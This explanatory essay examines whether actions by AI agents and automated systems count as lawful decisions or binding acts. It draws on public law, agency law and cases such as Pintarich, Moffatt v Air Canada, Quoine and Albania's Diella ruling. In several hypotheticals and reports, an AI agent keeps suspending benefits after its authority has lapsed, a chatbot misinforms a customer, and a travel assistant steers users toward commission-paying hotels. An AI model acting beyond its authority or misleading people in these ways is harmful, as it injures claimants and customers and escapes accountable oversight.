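Suppose the owner gives the instruction and the creditor then makes the broker bankrupt. The broker loses the power to sell, but the tokens stay where they are. The goods are still on the shelf, the instruction still exists, and the mandate token remains because only a termination removes it. The broker can therefore still sell despite lacking the power to, which Marino and colleagues call an illegitimate ability.

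The broker's duty to sell also remains after the bankruptcy, since no rule in the table removes it at that point. The broker is still obliged and physically able to sell, but no longer has the power to make a sale count. The two conditions treat only the ability without the power as a fault. They don't treat the duty as one, because the broker could still physically fulfil it.

If the creditor now seizes the goods, the duty to sell them remains even though the sale has become impossible, which makes it an ungrounded duty. A less troubling fault occurs after an ordinary sale, when the broker still has the power to sell goods that are already sold.

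These faults come from the order of events and can arise without anyone misbehaving. If a net has a limited number of tokens and a finite list of powers and duties, it has a finite number of possible situations, so a program could in principle examine them all. Marino and colleagues leave efficient ways of doing this to future work.

They also prove that changing the institutional rules never changes what the actors can do. In their model, the institutional layer records powers and duties but doesn't block actions. To remove the bankrupt broker's ability to sell, a designer has to change the operational layer, for example by making bankruptcy use up the mandate token. The designer can remove a leftover power or duty by changing the institutional rules, for example so that a sale also ends the power to sell.

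A designer could also formally fix the first fault by giving bankrupt brokers the power to sell. Marino and colleagues don't accept such a repair without an independent justification, because it might simply authorise the defect. They also require that a repair keep the intended outcomes possible (here a sale, a termination and a seizure), since a system in which nobody can do anything meets both conditions.

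### The same faults in the benefits office

Under the definition of formal legitimacy, the actor that has the ability must also hold the power. Applying this definition to the benefits office requires assuming that the AI agent's actions count as the office's own. Whether they do is a separate legal question.

Suppose the office's power to suspend payments under the address rule expires on 30 June, and nobody changes the AI agent's credentials. On the night of 1 July the agent can still suspend payments, although the office no longer has the power to do so. If the approved instruction has no end date, each suspension still follows it correctly. The Australian system that went on cancelling job seekers' payments after Parliament changed the law had a similar fault, and a clearer statute would not have stopped the software. In the benefits office, someone has to withdraw the agent's write access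 or set it to lapse on the same day as the power.

An appeals officer could face an impossible duty like the broker's. Suppose the officer has a duty to restore payments that the office stopped by mistake. The office then routes all changes to payment records through the AI agent, whose tools can suspend a payment but can't restore one. When the claimant with the mistyped postcode proves that she never moved, the officer has a duty to restore her payment and no way to do it.

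Marino and colleagues prefer to repair an ungrounded duty by removing it. That makes sense for a broker whose goods are gone. In the benefits office, it would bring the model into alignment by abolishing the claimant's remedy. It would be better to restore the officer's access to the payment system. Marino and colleagues would class this as an expansion, which needs an independent justification, but the claimant's entitlement seems to provide one.

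### Acts without power, and powers without justification

The model applies the changes in the table regardless of who acts, but it does not specify whether an act without power still takes effect. If the bankrupt broker sells the goods, the model removes the duty to sell from the set without specifying whether the buyer now owns them.

Institutions differ on whether an act has any effect when the person who did it lacked the power to do it. In NetBill, an acceptance by someone without the power creates no contract, whereas in Hart's example a county court order made without the power stands until a higher court quashes it. The law can also bind an organisation to some acts that it never authorised. The difference matters to a claimant whose benefit the office suspended without the power to do so. If the suspension has no effect, the office already owes her this month's money, but if it stands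 until a tribunal sets it aside, she has to appeal first, perhaps while behind on her rent.

The other limit is that formal institutional legitimacy, in this model, means only that a power backs every ability. If the office's rules gave it the power to suspend the benefit of anyone whose surname begins with M, and the AI agent could do so, the suspensions would meet the definition. Adding that power to the set I does not settle whether any office should have it, which is a question about legitimacy in the full sense.

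## Whose decision it is in public law

A court reviewing the 4,000 suspensions would start by checking whom the statute allows to suspend a payment. Most public bodies can do only what some law allows, unlike private people, who may generally do anything the law doesn't forbid. If a public body acts outside its powers, the act is "ultra vires", Latin for "beyond the powers", and a court can set it aside even if the body acted sensibly and in good faith.

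In 1921 an English court ruled against Fulham's council for running a laundry. A statute allowed the council to provide wash-houses where people could wash their own clothes, but the council had started a service in which its employees did the washing. The quality of their work made no difference, because the council had no power to run a laundry.

The same can happen to an order that everyone down the line has followed properly. Under an order it made in 2006, the UK Treasury froze the assets of suspected terrorists, and the banks did as instructed. In 2010 the Supreme Court held that the Treasury had no power to make the order. The government asked for time before the ruling took effect. The court refused, because the order had never had any legal force and a delay would have suggested that it had. Parliament passed an emergency act within days. (Since 2022, English courts have been able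 to delay a quashing order or limit it to the future, so a claimant may now win without undoing what has already happened to her.)

Some statutes also call for judgement in the individual case. In 1970 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled on a challenge to a ministry that gave grants for industrial equipment but refused them for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each, and the ministry refused it a grant. The judges accepted that the ministry could adopt such a rule, provided it stayed willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. British Oxygen lost because the ministry had listened to its case.

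The benefits office might do worse. If the statute says that it *may* suspend a payment, it can adopt the address rule as a policy. But if an AI agent applies the rule to everyone overnight, with no route for exceptions, nobody considers what the claimant with the mistyped postcode has to say.

### Passing a power on

A legislature that gives a power to a particular body has usually chosen that body for a reason, such as its expertise or its accountability to voters. The body therefore can't normally hand the power to someone else unless the statute permits it.

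The English Court of Appeal applied this rule to a suspension in 1953, in Barnard v National Dock Labour Board. Local boards had the power to discipline dockers. The London board left discipline to its port manager, who suspended some men without pay in a dispute over unloading sugar. The court declared the suspensions invalid because the manager had no disciplinary power of his own and the board had no authority to give him any.

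A smaller case from 1948, Allingham v Minister of Agriculture, is closer to the work of an AI agent. A wartime committee could order farmers to grow particular crops. It decided that two farmers should grow eight acres of sugar beet and left its executive officer to pick the field. The farmers didn't comply, and magistrates convicted them. An appeal court quashed the convictions because the law had given the decision to the committee, which therefore had to choose the field itself, even though that was the only detail left to settle.

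At the benefits office, the manager set the rule and left the AI agent to work out whether two differently written addresses are the same home. Whether that resembles choosing the field depends on the statute. Public bodies may use others to collect facts and do routine work, and matching addresses looks routine. But if the statute allows suspension only when the office "is satisfied" that someone has moved, the agent is doing much of what the office must do itself.

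Strictly, an office can't delegate a power to software, because a delegate must be able to hold the power and answer for its use, and software is not a legal person. An office that "delegates" suspensions to an AI agent has either used the agent as a tool to carry out its own decision, which is lawful in principle, or allowed suspensions that nobody with the power to suspend had decided on. It is hard to tell which has happened when the only human decision was about a general rule.

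### The Carltona doctrine

Statutes assign a minister thousands of decisions a year, and officials make almost all of them. Ministers could not do their jobs if the rule against delegation applied strictly inside a government department. English law deals with this problem through the Carltona doctrine.

During the Second World War, the Commissioners of Works requisitioned Carltona's factory under emergency regulations. An assistant secretary, a fairly senior civil servant, signed the notice. Carltona objected that the people who held the legal power had never considered the matter. In 1943 the Court of Appeal rejected the objection. Lord Greene, who gave the judgment, reasoned that ministers have far too many functions to handle each one personally, and that an authorised official's decision is legally the minister's own, so no delegation has taken place. The minister remains answerable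 to Parliament, including for leaving an important matter to someone too junior.

The doctrine does not apply where a statute requires the minister to decide personally. In 1973 a junior minister signed an order detaining Gerry Adams, later the leader of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin, without trial. Adams tried twice to escape and in 1975 was convicted of attempting to escape from lawful custody. The legislation allowed several ministers to sign such an order, but only the Secretary of State could decide to make one, and he had not considered the case. In 2020 the Supreme Court quashed the convictions because, without the Secretary of State's decision, the detention had been unlawful.

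There is an initial case for extending Carltona to AI agents. The argument from workload applies to 4,000 overnight cases at least as well as to wartime requisitions, and the minister still answers to Parliament. An AI agent also acts within the department and under its instructions, unlike an outside contractor.

Lord Greene's answer to the company, however, relied on an official having dealt with the matter. The doctrine treats one person's decision as another's, so if no official has made a decision, there is no decision to attribute to the minister. A department might reply that the official who approved the address rule decided all 4,000 cases in advance. That is plausible if the rule leaves nothing open, but less so if an AI agent has to interpret an instruction record by record. A minister can also choose an official senior enough for the task, as Lord Greene expected, and that official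 can bring an awkward case back to the minister.

The UK Parliament has legislated for decisions by computers rather than relying on the Carltona doctrine to cover them. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows certain benefit decisions to be made by an officer acting under the Secretary of State's authority or by a computer for whose operation an officer is responsible. The provision for officers restates Carltona, and Parliament would probably not have needed the provision for computers if the doctrine already covered them.

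Tax law reached the same result after litigation. In 2017 a tribunal cancelled a late-filing penalty against the company Khan Properties because a computer had imposed it, while the statute required an officer to do so. Parliament responded with the Finance Act 2020, which allowed HMRC to do by computer anything an officer could do under the tax legislation and treated this as having always been the law.

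### A letter that was not a decision

In Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation (2018), the Full Court of the Federal Court of Australia considered whether something a computer produces can be a decision. The taxpayer owed income tax and a large amount of interest on it. The law let the tax commissioner cancel some or all of the interest.

Pintarich had been in touch with the tax office about paying. In December 2014, one of its officers entered information into a system that produced standard letters. The resulting letter stated that the office would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including estimated interest, if he paid by the end of January. He took out a loan and paid on time. The tax office later told him that the payment covered only the tax and that he still owed more than A$300,000 in interest.

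Pintarich argued that the letter recorded a decision to cancel the rest of the interest and that the office had to stand by it. The officer gave evidence that he had made no such decision. He said he had meant to deal with the tax, and the template had produced wording about the interest that he did not intend.

The court found for the tax office by two to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington adopted a test from a 1999 immigration case, under which a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it in an outward act. The letter was an outward act, but the officer had never concluded that the interest should be waived, so no decision had been made.

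Justice Kerr disagreed. He thought that the legal idea of a decision had to change as technology changed how agencies decide things, and that part or all of a decision could now occur without human mental input. The letter had come from the tax office in the ordinary way, and it looked like a decision to anyone who received it. He was also concerned that the majority's test would let an agency disown a letter months later by giving evidence about what its officer had been thinking, which the recipient has no way of knowing. The majority regarded the facts as unusual and did not expect wide disruption. Australia's highest court declined to hear a further appeal.

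The result is odd because the tax office chose the template, operated the system and sent the letter, yet the person who believed the letter bore the cost of the mistake. A private company that sent the same letter to a customer might well have had to honour it.

The facts differ from a case involving an AI agent, because a person was involved throughout and the computer only filled in a template. But the majority's test creates more problems as human involvement shrinks. The manager at the benefits office reached a conclusion about a rule, but nobody there reached one about any of the 4,000 claimants. The court did not have to decide whether a conclusion about a rule is enough. An AI agent may well generate a page of reasoning before each suspension, but that would probably not satisfy the test, since the majority looked for a conclusion in the mind of the authorised officer.

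If the suspensions are not decisions, the claimant seems to benefit, because the office has not validly stopped her money. But she may also lose her right of appeal, because statutes often give a right to appeal against a "decision", and an agency could argue that there was none. She would then need some other route to court, which is usually slower and more expensive than a benefits tribunal.

### Statutes that supply the decision-maker

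A legislature can specify whose decision a computer's output is, and Australia's has often done so. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the Secretary, who heads the department, arrange for computer programs to be used under the Secretary's control for any purpose for which the Secretary may make decisions. A decision produced by such a program counts as the Secretary's own. The Migration Act 1958 has a similar provision for the immigration minister, and also lets the minister replace some computer-based decisions with ones more favourable to the person affected.

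Where these provisions apply, they remove the difficulty in Pintarich, because the program's output counts as a decision by an identifiable official and the claimant can appeal against it. The provisions do not make the decision lawful. If one had covered the Australian system that kept applying the old rule to job seekers, the cancellations would have counted as the Secretary's decisions but would still have been unlawful.

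The law is less clear when the statute requires a state of mind. The New South Wales Ombudsman encountered this problem when Revenue NSW, the state's revenue agency, automated orders that took unpaid fines directly from people's bank accounts. People on low incomes complained of finding their accounts empty. In advice the Ombudsman published in 2021, lawyers said that the statute gave the agency a discretion that an authorised person had to exercise, and that nobody was exercising it under the automated process. A provision like section 6A would have identified the decision-maker, but lawyers could still argue over whether a program can be "satisfied" of anything.

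Germany is stricter about which decisions a machine may make. Since 2017, section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act has allowed a fully automated administrative act only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion means that the authority may choose between several lawful outcomes. A margin of assessment exists where the law leaves an evaluation to the authority and the courts review it only in part, as with the grading of an examination. Deciding whether two spellings refer to the same flat is fact-finding, which a court can review in full, so section 35a would probably not stop an AI agent from doing it. Choosing whether to suspend a payment or send a letter first would involve discretion.

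An act that breaches section 35a is unlawful but not necessarily void. German law generally treats an unlawful administrative act as effective until someone has it annulled, unless the defect is both serious and obvious. The claimant would have to object in time.

German benefits offices work under a separate provision, section 31a of Book X of the Social Code. It needs no further law to authorise each use, and it does not mention discretion. An office may fully automate an act if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case, but it must consider relevant facts the person has supplied that the automated process would miss. A claimant who had already written to say her postcode was wrong would have a strong complaint.

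Sweden is more permissive than either. Its Administrative Procedure Act of 2017 simply lists automated decisions alongside those that officials make alone or together.

France's Constitutional Council addressed self-learning algorithms after the French parliament, in 2018, widened the circumstances in which an algorithm could be the sole basis for an administrative decision about an individual. Senators objected that, with such algorithms, the administration would no longer know the rules it was applying and would in effect have given up its power to make them.

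On 12 June 2018 the Council upheld the law with conditions. The administration must define the rules and criteria in advance, and it must be able to explain to the person affected, in detail and in an intelligible form, how the system handled their case. If it can't disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, it can't base a decision on the algorithm alone. A decision based on the algorithm alone also may not use sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. If someone files an administrative appeal, the administration can't rely only on the algorithm when it reconsiders the case. From these conditions the Council concluded that an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the control and approval of the body responsible for it cannot be the sole basis for an individual decision.

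| Law | Whose decision | Which decisions a machine may make | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, social security | The Secretary's | Any that the Secretary may make | Program runs under the Secretary's control |
| UK, social security | The Secretary of State's | Those under the listed benefit laws | An officer is responsible for operating the computer |
| Germany, section 35a | The authority's | Those without discretion or a margin of assessment | A legal provision permits it |
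| Germany, section 31a | The benefits authority's | Those that give no reason for individual handling | Authority considers relevant facts the person supplied |
| France, 2018 ruling | The administration's | Those that follow rules and criteria fixed in advance | Detailed explanation; fresh look on appeal; no sensitive data |

Legislators wrote these provisions with conventional programs in mind. The Australian one could cover an AI agent without a change of wording, although "under the Secretary's control" may become harder to show when nobody can predict the agent's steps. The French conditions would be the hardest for an AI agent to meet. An instruction such as "suspend payments where the claimant appears to have moved" is hardly a set of criteria fixed in advance, and an office would struggle to explain in detail why the model treated two addresses as different. A model's explanation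 of its own output may not describe the computation that produced it. The ban on self-revising algorithms might not apply, since a language model usually doesn't revise itself while it is running.

### Reform in the UK and Australia

British and Australian provisions of this kind have grown up statute by statute, so whether a computer may decide something can depend on which act a department is using. The Law Commission, which recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, added public-sector automated decision-making to its programme of work in September 2025, citing the lack of a specific legal framework as a reason. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives people safeguards against significant decisions made solely by machine, including the right to contest them and to obtain human intervention. But these safeguards are rules about personal data, and they don't determine whether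 the department had the power to decide or whether a computer could exercise it.

In Australia, pressure for reform came from Robodebt, an unlawful scheme for recovering welfare debts. A royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions in 2023, and the Attorney-General's Department began consulting on one in November 2024. A narrower change will require organisations under the Privacy Act, including federal agencies, to state in their privacy policies from 10 December 2026 what kinds of significant decisions they leave wholly or largely to computer programs, and what personal information those programs use. A claimant could learn from such a policy that a program might suspend her payment, but not whether any statute allows it to.

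### Albania's virtual minister

Albania appeared to go further than any of these countries by giving the office of minister to software. The software, Diella, began as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's online services portal. According to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026), Prime Minister Edi Rama gave it the title of minister of state for artificial intelligence in September 2025, with a role in public procurement. It has no ministry building, staff or budget.

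Although Diella had been announced as a minister, the presidential decree that appointed Albania's cabinet did not list it among the 16 members, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). Rama himself received responsibility for the "establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister.

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down that assignment, which appeared in the separate decrees appointing the prime minister and the cabinet. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister a responsibility found nowhere in the constitution or statute. They also relied on the separation of powers and the rules for appointing ministers.

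The Court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026. In its notice of the decision, which the Kosovan newspaper Epoka e Re reproduced in *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), the Court considers three kinds of case that the constitution allows it to hear.

It can review whether general rules are compatible with the constitution. But this provision applied only to the prime minister and did not by itself create powers or structures.

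It can settle disputes over powers between branches of the state. The members of parliament could not bring one, because they were neither a party to such a dispute nor directly harmed by it.

The Court can also examine whether the holders of constitutional offices were eligible and properly appointed. It found no actual officeholder whose appointment it could examine, regardless of how the decrees were worded.

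The Court published its full reasons on 9 November. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes a passage from them describing the virtual minister as an AI program that has no legal capacity or rights of its own and cannot act independently. The rules on who may become a minister therefore do not apply to it. It is also not a ministry, because it has no organisation, assets or legal responsibility of its own.

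ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* points out that the request failed because of limits on the Court's jurisdiction. 24 ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) quotes the full judgment as saying that, in the circumstances, there was no place for examining the merits. The Court therefore did not rule that the appointment was constitutional, although some headlines could leave that impression.

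Judges Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi dissented. They would have examined the merits and struck the provisions down. In their view, a minister must be a natural person who carries political and legal responsibility for decisions, and an AI system can't perform that function. They argued that presenting Diella as a minister conflicts with the laws on how the government is organised, so the title was not just a political choice or a matter of image.

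A third judge agreed with the result but objected to how the Court reached it. In the concurring opinion, summarised in Radio Nacional (2026), the judge held that the individual character of the provisions was enough to decide the case. The applicants had not raised a dispute over powers or a question of eligibility, so the judge thought the Court should not have ruled on either. The judge feared that these rulings might later prevent someone else from bringing the same questions to court.

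The majority's reasoning awkwardly resembles that in Pintarich. The tax letter did not bind the tax office because no mind had produced it, and the majority did not review Diella's title because there was no person behind it. Both complaints were about the absence of a human, and that absence helped defeat them. The dissenting judges drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact, as Justice Kerr did in Australia.

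The majority nevertheless said, in general terms, that using AI in government cannot change the constitutional and legal order for exercising public powers. A technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace those powers, which remain with the bodies and officials to whom the constitution or statute gave them. Those bodies and officials always remain responsible for anything done through an AI system in exercising their powers. Radio Nacional also lists conditions that the Court set for public use of AI, including a clear and foreseeable legal framework, human and institutional supervision, protection against discrimination, and a way to suspend the system if someone may have manipulated its data.

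Because the Court decided nothing on the merits, these statements are probably better read as guidance than as a ruling on any particular system. If a power can't pass to software, an award that Diella made alone would be either the contracting authority's own act or no valid act at all, and a losing bidder would need to know which. The bidder can learn from the Court's statement on responsibility whom to complain to, but not whether the award stands in the meantime.

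No losing bidder seems to have faced this problem yet. In October 2025, DW found no evidence that Diella had a real decision-making role, and an IT specialist it interviewed called the system just a chatbot. Almost a year later, the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network found that Diella's part in public tenders was still unclear. ABC Color reports that the head of the procurement agency told the network the project was still in development, and that officials had only just finished drafting its technical specifications.

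Even in its planned role, the AI would make recommendations for a human procurement expert to review, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member*, a law firm's account. Its four tasks would be helping to draft the terms of a tender, specifying who may bid, setting price limits and checking that the documents are complete. On paper this is the kind of advisory system that governments have used for years, though whoever sets the eligibility criteria and the price limit has considerable influence over who wins.

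Critics had found that Diella lacked the clear legal framework the Court demanded. KShH and SCiDEV (2025), an Albanian human-rights organisation and a research centre, concluded that the government had introduced Diella without a clear legal basis or a full analysis of the risks to human rights. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (August 2026) reported that the government had promised auditable decisions but had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders. By then, prosecutors were investigating senior officials at the agency that built Diella over allegedly rigged tenders, though the tenders under investigation did not include Diella's development.

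The title of minister has remained in use since the judgment. On 17 November, eight days after the Court published its reasons, 24 ore still called Diella a minister in *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026), a report on a video in which the avatar presented a reform of centralised procurement.

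## When an organisation is bound by what its AI agent does

Private law often protects outsiders from an organisation's internal rules, so a court may hold a company to a contract that the company's own rules forbade. However, a court may set aside an act that a public body had no power to perform.

Suppose a company's head of purchasing may commit it to purchases of up to €50,000. After a bad quarter, the board lowers her limit to €20,000 and tells her, but not the suppliers. She then orders a €30,000 printing machine. The company can discipline her for breaking the rule, but it still has to pay for the machine, because the supplier had dealt with her for years and had no reason to think her authority had changed.

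### Three ways to bind a principal

These rules belong to agency law, which covers people (legal agents) who act for someone else (the principal). The main American summary is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. US courts often follow it, although it is not a statute.

A legal agent has actual authority to take an action when she reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants her to take it. The head of purchasing had actual authority to buy the machine before the board lowered her limit.

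Apparent authority exists when an outsider reasonably believes that someone has authority, and the belief comes from something the principal said or did. After the board lowered the limit, the head of purchasing still had apparent authority, because the company had left her in the job and had always paid for her orders. Her own assurance that she had authority would not have been enough. A supplier who knew about the new limit couldn't have relied on her apparent authority.

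Ratification is approval after the event. If a clerk with no authority orders a van, and the company finds out but keeps and uses the van, the company has ratified the purchase. The principal, here the company, generally has to know the important facts before it can ratify.

### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

Under the Restatement, an agency relationship requires a principal to agree that "another person" will act on the principal's behalf and under its control, and that person must also agree. Software is not a legal person and can't consent. Actual authority is also hard to apply to software, because it depends on what the legal agent reasonably believes. A comment in the Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction in ways nobody foresaw.

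A company is bound by contracts that its software makes. The law treats the software's act as the act of whoever uses it, much as it treats a vending machine's act as its owner's. In a 1971 English case about a car park, Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by holding it out as ready to take money, and the customer accepts by paying. The contract therefore does not depend on whether the machine had authority.

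A company may therefore have less protection from its AI agent's mistakes than from a clerk's. If a clerk exceeds his authority, the outsider has to show that it was reasonable to believe he had it. If the software's act counts as the company's own, the company has to find another way to avoid being bound, usually through the law of mistake. A court could still apply the test of reasonable belief by analogy.

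### Statutes on contracts made by software

The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999 that nearly every state has adopted, calls such software an "electronic agent". The name is misleading, because the drafters regarded the software as a tool. Under Minnesota's version, *Automated Transactions*, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. The ordinary law of contract determines the terms.

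Another section of the uniform act attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. To attribute an act is to treat it as that of a particular person or organisation. The section covers an order from a computer that someone has programmed to buy goods when stock runs low. The drafters had in mind programs that follow preset instructions, but they foresaw software that learns and rewrites its own instructions, and expected courts to adapt.

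The uniform act protects an individual who makes an error when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, for instance by typing 1,000 instead of 100. If the software offered no chance to prevent or correct the error, the individual can escape the contract by promptly reporting the error and returning the goods, provided they haven't benefited from them. A company whose own AI agent orders 1,000 items instead of 100 can't use this rule and generally has to rely on its contract or the ordinary law of mistake.

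In July 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has legal force only where a country enacts it. Article 5 prevents a court from refusing to recognise a contract solely because no human reviewed or intervened in the steps that formed it. Article 7 lets the parties agree on a procedure for attributing what an automated system does. Without one, an action is "attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose". An unexpected result does not by itself prevent attribution.

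Companies often rent their AI agents from a provider, so it may be unclear who "uses" the system. In its guide to the Model Law, UNCITRAL (2025) recommends looking for the person with the strongest link to the action, based on factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. That person need not have known what the system was doing.

Attribution identifies the person behind an action but does not settle who is liable for it. Under Article 8, an optional provision, the other party also can't rely on an action if the company could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it. If a café's AI agent orders 4,000 litres of milk instead of the usual 40, the order is the café's, but a dairy that has delivered 40 litres every week probably couldn't enforce it. In such extreme cases, Article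 8 has much the same effect as the requirement of reasonable belief in apparent authority.

### A chatbot and a bereavement fare

An organisation may also have to pay compensation for information its software gives, even if no contract contains those terms. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which hears small claims, considered a claim about false information from an airline's chatbot.

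Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that a traveller could book at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The reply linked to another page on the site, where the airline stated that it did not give the reduction after travel. Moffatt flew and applied in time. The airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused the refund.

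Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The argument would be surprising even for a human employee, since companies are regularly liable for what their staff tell customers. The tribunal took the argument to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Customers had no reason to think that one page was more reliable than another.

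The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and suffers a loss. It did not find that the chatbot had authority to change the airline's policy, or that Air Canada had agreed to a cheaper fare. The distinction had little practical effect here, because the tribunal calculated the damages as the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the reduced fares would have cost.

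*Moffatt* is a small-claims decision that does not bind other courts, though people often cite it as if it had settled the law on AI agents. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms without producing them, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether a suitable term would have protected the airline. The chatbot only gave information, whereas an AI agent might have issued the refund.

### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

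The law of mistake often depends on what each side knew, a test that is hard to apply when two programs make a contract with no person watching. The Singapore Court of Appeal dealt with this problem in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a dispute over 13 cryptocurrency trades.

Quoine ran an exchange and made most of the standing offers to buy and sell on it. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update its trading program to match. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing new orders for trades between Ether and Bitcoin. By 19 April, few orders remained.

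The shortage distorted the exchange's calculations, so its software flagged two customers who had borrowed Ether as possibly unable to repay and automatically bought Ether for them at the best available price. B2C2, a trading firm, had a program that normally set its prices from the orders on the exchange. There were now too few orders, so the program used a fallback price of 10 Bitcoin for one Ether, about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received 3,092 Bitcoin for 309 Ether.

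Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although its terms described completed orders as irreversible. B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine argued that the customers had been mistaken about the price. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. A court may also set a contract aside if the other party should have known and behaved unconscionably. But no human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened.

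Quoine asked the court to imagine the traders meeting in person just before the deal. Four of the five judges rejected this as artificial, because the parties had chosen to trade through programs and had not reserved a right to review the results. They instead examined what the programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the contracts were made. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he had set out to exploit that.

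The programmer was Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2. The trial judge had found that he included the fallback price mainly to keep the program running and to protect the firm from unexpected events, and that he had not seriously considered that anyone would trade at that price. The majority accepted these findings. They also held that the customers' mistake was about how the exchange would work, not about a term of their contracts with B2C2. B2C2 won its contract claim.

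Judge Jonathan Mance dissented. He thought any human trader who saw the prices would have recognised a fundamental mistake, and Boonen had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "major Quoine database breakdown". Nobody else had yet acquired an interest in the assets, so Mance would have allowed the trades to be undone. He also raised, without deciding, a question about apparent authority, because most of the Bitcoin that Quoine's software sold for one customer was not in the customer's account, and Quoine can't have had actual authority to sell it.

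The majority's approach relies on the programs being deterministic, which let the court trace the price of 10 Bitcoin back to the person who typed it in. If an AI agent had arrived at that price by itself, there might be no such person. The model's developers would know nothing about the deal, and the trading firm might have given the agent only a general instruction to make a profit.

The majority also considered what the person running a program learns before the contract is made, an approach that would be easier to apply to AI agents. Suppose a manager notices that the firm's AI agent is buying from a seller who has left a zero off every price, and lets it continue. The firm would struggle to deny knowing about the mistake. Refusing to look would not necessarily help, since the court treats wilful blindness as actual knowledge. But a manager who honestly never checks may learn nothing,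 which gives the firm a troubling reason not to supervise its AI agent. UNCITRAL considered adding guidance on state of mind to the Model Law but decided to leave the question to judges.

### Divided loyalty

Agency law also protects the principal by requiring the legal agent to put the principal's interests first. Cheong and co-authors argue in *Agents Aren't Agents* that AI agents could not meet this duty even if the law made them persons. A human legal agent normally serves one principal in a given matter, unless everyone consents otherwise. An AI agent's behaviour depends on the company that trained the model, the company that hosts it, the developer who built a product around it, and the user. If their instructions conflict, the developer's may override the user's for safety. Without these safety constraints, the software would obey the user alone, but it would also carry out illegal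 or harmful orders.

Cheong and co-authors also consider treating the AI agent as a subagent, someone a legal agent appoints to do part of the work. A subagent must be personally liable to the principal and put the principal's interests ahead of those of the appointing agent. Software has no assets to pay compensation with, and the provider's instructions can take precedence over the user's.

The provider is therefore the only plausible legal agent. In one of their examples, a fictional literary agency, LitAI, uses AI agents to pitch novels to publishers, and LitAI itself is the author's legal agent. But a traveller who books through an airline's own AI agent is an outsider dealing with the airline, even if the software seems helpful.

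Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, also reject the idea that software is a legal agent, but they are more optimistic about controlling it. They use agency law to identify problems to prevent, and look to software engineering for solutions. One is the application programming interface (API), through which one program requests a service from another. A shop's API accepts only the kinds of request the shop has chosen to allow, so it can block an improper order before it takes effect. They point out that online retail in the US already handles more than $1 trillion of sales using this kind of infrastructure.

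Desai and Riedl's other solution is to train models to behave in line with human values. They acknowledge that computer science currently has no counterpart to the legal duties on loyalty and conflicts of interest, and propose including those duties in the training.

APIs seem better at stopping an AI agent from exceeding its authority than at making it loyal. A travel assistant could steer its user towards a hotel chain that pays the assistant's provider a commission, while sending only requests that the hotel's API allows. Better training could help, but the provider earning the commission may also control the training. The objection about loyalty therefore remains strong for users, but it doesn't help a company escape a contract, because a supplier's claim doesn't depend on whose interests the company's AI agent was serving.

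### The shops run by AI managers

Duet's May 2026 article for the World Economic Forum, *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority*, describes two businesses managed by AI agents. The startup Andon Labs set them up to see how AI agents would run real businesses without human oversight. An agent called Mona runs a café in Stockholm, and another, Luna, runs a shop in San Francisco that took more than $1,000 in its first four days. The agents set prices, manage stock, deal with suppliers, interview job applicants and choose whom to hire.

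Mona ordered large amounts of supplies that did not match the menu it had designed. Luna's pricing was internally consistent but economically flawed. Duet attributes such failures partly to unclear boundaries and too little oversight, and doesn't report any dispute over whether the orders were binding.

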